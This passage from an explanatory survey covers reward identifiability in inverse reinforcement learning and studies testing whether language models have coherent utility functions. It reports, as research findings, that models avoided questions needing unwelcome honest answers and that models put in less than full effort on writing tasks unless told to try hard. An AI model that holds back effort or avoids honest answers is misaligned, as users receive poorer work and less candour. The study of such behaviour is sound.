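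An objective may also involve facts that no change of environment can test. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a robot is rewarded only for riding the lift, getting 1 when the lift stops at the first floor and 0.5 when it stops at the second. A second robot has these two rewards swapped. Whatever the odds of each stop, both robots rank policies by how many rides they bring and how soon, so they agree in every environment. They would disagree if they could choose between a ride that ends at the first floor and one that ends at the second. But no transition dynamics allows that choice, because a ride is a single action with a single set of odds. The robots therefore have different objectives if preferences between imaginary lotteries count as facts, but the same objective if only behaviour in possible environments counts.

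### Watching one system in several environments

When two objectives lead to different behaviour in a new environment, an observer can use that behaviour to tell them apart. Economists have a practical reason to identify people's rewards. Cao and colleagues recall Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people change how they make decisions when government policy changes, so a model that merely fits their past behaviour will fail to predict their response. Predicting it requires knowing the rewards they actually face.

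Cao and colleagues first count how many numbers a single environment leaves undetermined. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, an environment with n states and k actions has nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in total, so n numbers remain free, corresponding to the values of the n states. The cleaning robot has four rewards and two observable frequencies, which leaves two numbers free, one for each room.

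They then prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, reduce the freedom to a single constant added to every reward. In the door example, suppose two reward functions both fit the robot's behaviour and differ by shaping with a kitchen potential that is d higher than the hall potential. The rewards for cleaning fix both potentials, so d must be the same before and after the repair. This gap must add 0.9 × 0.8 × d = 0.72d to the reward for trying the door from the hall while it sticks, but 0.9d once it is repaired. A single reward function can meet both requirements only if d is 0. An observer who sees the robot both before and after the repair can therefore rule out the strange rewards of 14.4 and −16.4.

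*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether two environments or discount factors are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has n unknown state values, and because both environments share one reward function, the 2n values must satisfy a set of linear equations. The reward is known up to a constant if and only if these equations leave exactly one degree of freedom. If they leave more, a third environment may help.

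These results assume that rewards don't depend on the next state. If rewards can depend on it, new dynamics still help in the lift example. An observer who learns that a ride is worth 2 at even odds and 3.6 at 90 percent can work out that the rewards are 4 and 0. With three floors, the observer would need three suitably different sets of odds. But the ambiguity from ordinary shaping remains under every change of dynamics, so this kind of evidence can never remove it. The assumption removes it by selecting, up to a constant, the one member of each shaping class that doesn't depend on the next state, if there is one. This works like gauge fixing, so someone who thinks that shaping is purely conventional can accept Cao and colleagues' theorem without changing their mind.

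Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an experimenter who can impose any transition dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If the experimenter has to pick from a fixed list of environments, greedily choosing the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

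This assumes that the system pursues the same reward function everywhere and that the observer knows how noisy its choices are. The observer can test the first assumption by watching the system in extra environments. The cleaning robot's behaviour with two doors gives four frequencies, while its rewards, apart from the constant, contain only three numbers. If no values of those three numbers reproduce all four frequencies, either the robot's objective or its way of making mistakes changed along with the door, or its rewards depend on more than the room and the action.

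## Whether language models have preferences stable enough to describe

An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea has no utility function, because the number for tea would have to be higher than itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the choice of zero and unit, but only if those preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms. We therefore need evidence that a language model has a utility function before we ask which parts of that function are conventional.

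Language models often give different answers to nearly the same question. If the variation is only measurement noise, it should average out when researchers repeat the question in different ways. If the model's preference depends on context, its answers should shift in the same direction whenever the context changes. If the model has no preference, its answers should depend on irrelevant details, such as which option comes first.

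### Forced choices between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they showed each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs of outcomes that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

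To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as varying randomly from one question to the next, along a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. The chance that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the language model picks x 76 percent of the time. The fitted utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, and the noise serves as the measuring rod, as it does for a Boltzmann-rational agent.

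To test for coherence, the researchers repeatedly drew three outcomes at random and checked whether the model's preferences between them formed a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of these triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. The researchers also used the fitted utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

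The absence of cycles is evidence only that a model's preferences can be ranked, so the researchers also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

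Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive, and took this as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming complete. But the completeness axiom allows indifference, so an agent that is indifferent between most options can still satisfy it. Decisiveness is better evidence that preferences are strong than that they are complete.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios. Preferences were transitive in 99.78 percent of triples, and the fitted utilities agreed with 92.79 percent of the choices. But this was a fairly easy test. The scenarios came in sets of three, with one supporting an educational principle, one neutral and one contradicting it, so many of the comparisons probably had an obvious answer.

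### Which findings depend on the scale

Most of the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues survive a change of zero and unit.

| Finding | What it depends on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest models have few cycles | Which option the model picks | Yes |
| Utilities predict held-back choices | Differences in utility relative to the noise | Yes |
| GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan | Equal utilities | Yes |
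| GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically | Sums that it likes as much as $1,000 now | Yes |
| Lotteries are worth about the average of their prizes | The gap between two utilities | The equality does, but the size of the gap depends on the unit |
| More capable models have more similar utilities | The cosine similarity between lists of utilities | Only with a rule for choosing the zero |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction from zero. Suppose one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them −1, 0 and 1. Their preferences are exact opposites, and the cosine similarity is −1. If we add 10 to all six numbers, no preference changes, but the similarity rises to 0.99. We can avoid this by first shifting each model's utilities so that they average zero, because the cosine then equals the ordinary correlation.

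The exchange rates survive but are easy to misread. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same slope a, the number of people from the second who are worth one person from the first is

n = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a).

This number can be large either because the model favours one country strongly or because it hardly responds to the number of people. For example, n is 10 with a slope of 1 and a gap of 2.3 between the b's, but also with a slope of 0.1 and a gap of 0.23. If the spreads are all 1, the first model would save one person from the favoured country over one from the other country 95 percent of the time, and the second would do so only 56 percent of the time. Both models "would trade ten lives for one", although the second is close to indifferent between any two such options.

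### Seven versions of one outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and used a ladder of seven versions of each, made up of the original, three worse versions and three better ones. A ladder might run from a generator that barely works to an excellent one. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements about other outcomes, 20 times each, 10 in each order. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and comparison statement. A curve passes the test of "strict monotonicity" if the win rate never falls from one version to the next better one. For the models they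 tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the table gives the share of curves that passed and the share in which a statistical test detected a trend across the seven versions.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Detectable trend, reasoning off | Detectable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
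| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale, and that reasoning helps more than size does. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger standard model both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by at least 17 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's by almost 9.

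The measure is strict because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, and each curve has six steps at which this can happen. If the steps were independent, the standard model's 41.3 percent would mean that its win rate held steady or rose at 86 percent of them, and Nano's 25.3 percent would mean 80 percent. The best-fitting rising curves also match the data closely, with an average R² of 0.93 across all the models (1 would be a perfect fit).

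An agent could fail even if it fit Thurstone's model perfectly. Suppose a comparison statement has an average utility of 0 with a spread of 1, the fourth version on a ladder has an average of 1 with a spread of 0.5, and the fifth has an average of 1.2 with a spread of 1.5. The fifth version beats the fourth in 55 percent of direct comparisons. But the fourth beats the comparison statement 81 percent of the time, while the fifth beats it only 75 percent of the time because the fifth's utility varies more. The curve therefore falls from the fourth version to the fifth, even though average utility rises and the preferences contain no cycle.

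The results therefore conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. Seven versions make 21 pairs, and each pair forms a triple with the comparison statement. If each triple independently had a 1 percent chance of containing a cycle, about 19 percent of curves would contain at least one, close to the failure rate of Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are also more alike than outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500, so small disturbances are more likely to reverse a choice between them.

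The measure is lenient in another respect, because a flat curve also passes. A coherent model can produce a flat curve if it prefers a cure for Alzheimer's disease to every generator on the ladder, since its win rates for the generators will all be zero. But so can a model that ignores the differences between generators. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average and the lowest shares of detectable trends in the table. Reasoning lowered that share in all six models, so some of the improvement in monotonicity may come from curves becoming flatter.

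Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers picked out 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then helped decide which ladders were good enough by comparing each ladder's seven versions in pairs, ranking them, and looking for steps that changed more than the intended property. This reduced 146 ladders to 100. The test might therefore measure agreement with GPT-5.5, especially as 29 of the ladders concern American politics and policies, where people can disagree about which version is "better".

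But the tested models mostly shared its rankings. When they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the higher-ranked one 97.3 percent of the time on average, and the standard GPT-5.4 did so 99 percent of the time. So the failures mostly conflict with the models' own direct choices. The vetting still doesn't guarantee that neighbouring versions differ enough to matter when a model compares them with something else.

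Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures aren't just noise, because noise would affect all subjects equally. Without reasoning, 68 percent of curves about life and species passed, but only 38 percent of those about personal freedom did. This argument is weak because noise does more damage where options are close in value, so the failures it causes need not be spread evenly. The comparison also uses only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom, and the religion category, which did almost as badly, has only one.

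However, the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the answers, and they report that the models usually picked the same option nearly every time. Many of the dips must therefore come from the sentences themselves. Researchers could write each version in several ways and average the results. If the dips remained, they would count against a stable preference; otherwise, they would be a fault of the measurement.

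### Answer order and the option of having no preference

When neither option was a clear favourite, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format requires a choice. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into an even split, and they found that the averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

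The improvement shows that averaging removes the effect of order, but not what the effect means. Averaging would also help if a model had a definite preference and a separate habit of picking the first option.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) estimated the habit of favoring one position separately from preferences between the options. They gave 20 models choices between questions to answer or tasks to do, and had them start on the one they chose. In their analysis, the log odds of choosing one option over the other equal the difference between the options' scores plus a constant for position. In some models, the constant was so large that the model would pick one position at least 76 percent of the time when the options had equal scores.

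Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the models that strongly tended to choose an option by its position, the correlation was −0.60, and a version based only on ranks was no longer statistically significant. For choices between tasks from various occupations, excluding those models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider a model with cycles incoherent, whatever causes them. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the model's choices. But a habit of picking the first option can produce cycles even in a model with perfectly ordered preferences, so part of the reported growth in coherence may be the loss of this habit.

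A model's apparent preferences may disappear if it can decline to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without a middle option, its answers produced a ranking of the countries, much as in the work of Mazeika and colleagues.

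A ranking that persists once we average over the order of the options reflects some real tendency rather than an artefact, because an exactly indifferent model should split evenly between two countries. The neutral answers might also come from training to say that all lives are equal, not from indifference. But the experiment shows that the tendency is too weak, or too easily overridden, to appear when a neutral answer is available. We can't tell this from an exchange rate of ten to one, because a nearly indifferent model can have the same rate.

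Allowing neutral answers can also change how closely models' stated values appear to match their choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares how models rank values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences, and the two rankings then agreed much better. When models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the agreement fell to around zero or below. We can't tell from this whether the models had no preference or just preferred not to state one.

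### Contexts and characters

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on wording. They translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated, which is good evidence that its answers don't depend mainly on accidents of wording. But a log about a plotting library is irrelevant to the questions, so adding it doesn't test whether relevant context would change the utilities.

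Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task a model is working on affects its preferences. Five models chose between outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Across 50 outcomes, the rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation was high even though 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, because the typical move was only two or three places. All the models may agree that curing a disease is better than owing money, while the order of similar outcomes depends on the task.

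Some changes concerned questions that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when working on a video script and for none in the other contexts. Because the order of the outcomes changed, choosing a different zero or unit for the preference scale cannot remove these differences.

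In a separate experiment, the same team asked models to compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the sampling temperature. Chance alone would give about 5 percent, so the effect of context is more than noise. It does not necessarily show that the model's own values changed, because a model writing a script for someone else may be guessing what that person would say. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open.

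Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes vary by a factor of 2.47 between contexts for the median pair. They calculate these rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues, by setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. The resulting ratio compares two improvements on "no change", so changing the scale of the utilities doesn't affect it. But it doesn't measure how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. Suppose that each tenfold increase in a sum of money adds 1 to its utility, so that $1 million has a utility of 6. If preventing a death has a utility of 6 in one context and 12 in another, the ratio of its utility to that of $1 million doubles, but the equivalent sum rises from $1 million to $1 trillion.

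Some of the variation in these ratios must also be noise. The factor compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, and these would differ even if the model's preferences didn't change. Ratios are especially unstable for outcomes close to "no change", where a small shift in utility can double or triple the ratio.

Asking a model to play a character has a larger effect. Gilg and colleagues found a correlation of −0.146 between Gemma-3-27B's utilities as its usual assistant and its utilities as an evil character. A correlation of −1 would mean the character wanted exactly the opposite of what the assistant wants, so its preferences are closer to being unrelated. The internal preference vector learned from the assistant also weakly predicts the character's preferences, so the model seems to acquire different preferences in the role rather than lose them altogether. Anyone describing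 what Gemma values therefore has to specify which character it is playing.

Preferences can depend on context and still be coherent. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model is more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggests buying for pleasure as when it suggests a practical purchase. People do much the same, which is reasonable because luxury matters more in a special treat than in an everyday purchase. We can describe such a model as having fixed preferences if we count "a premium product as a treat" and "a premium product for everyday use" as separate options.

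If we could describe every question as offering slightly different outcomes, no two answers would ever conflict, and no pattern of answers would count as incoherent. Testing for coherence therefore requires deciding which differences can be reasons for a preference. The purpose of a purchase is plausibly such a reason, but the order in which the options are listed isn't. It is harder to defend letting a choice between a death and an AI's self-modification depend on the kind of text the model is writing.

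Numerical answers seem to be less consistent than choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for judgments such as how much a person with stated preferences would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this doesn't show that they lack preferences of their own. But it is a reason not to rely on a model's numbers just because its choices are well ordered.

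### From choosing to acting

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles models state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios are still hypothetical, since a model faces no consequences for deciding where to send an imaginary trolley.

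In one set of experiments, models had to do what they chose. When offered a short and a long version of the same task, more capable models were more likely to choose the short one for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work of the same length. All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The models also ranked types of question similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. These tendencies are hard to explain as noise, but language models supplied the labels describing the questions, and the real cause might be some other feature that correlates with those labels.

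A preference that shows up in one kind of choice may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to standard questionnaires with moves in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in their answers than in their moves. A move in a game also depends on what the model expects its partner to do, so a researcher who misjudges those expectations may mistake their effect for a difference in values.

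Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving a thousand people from a certain country. Other models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

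Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. This alone wouldn't show that the preferences lack force, because an agent with no reason to save effort should do its best for any good outcome, however small. But the models weren't doing their best, since adding an instruction to make a strong effort produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time. Consequences did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome.

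Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the utilities don't describe desires that motivate the models. The results support this for writing quality in these seven models. They don't show that the choices were meaningless, since a model may reliably pick one outcome over another when asked without tending to connect that outcome with the quality of its prose. It may also not believe that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted the models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So it matters which behaviour a claim about a model's values is supposed to predict.

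A utility function can be useful even if it fits imperfectly. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models fall short of maximising expected utility, but that researchers can still estimate their utilities, ask them for their beliefs, and work out how much of a bad result comes from false beliefs and how much from misaligned preferences. This method depends on the models reporting their beliefs accurately, which they may not do, and a constructivist would regard the separation of beliefs from preferences as a convention.
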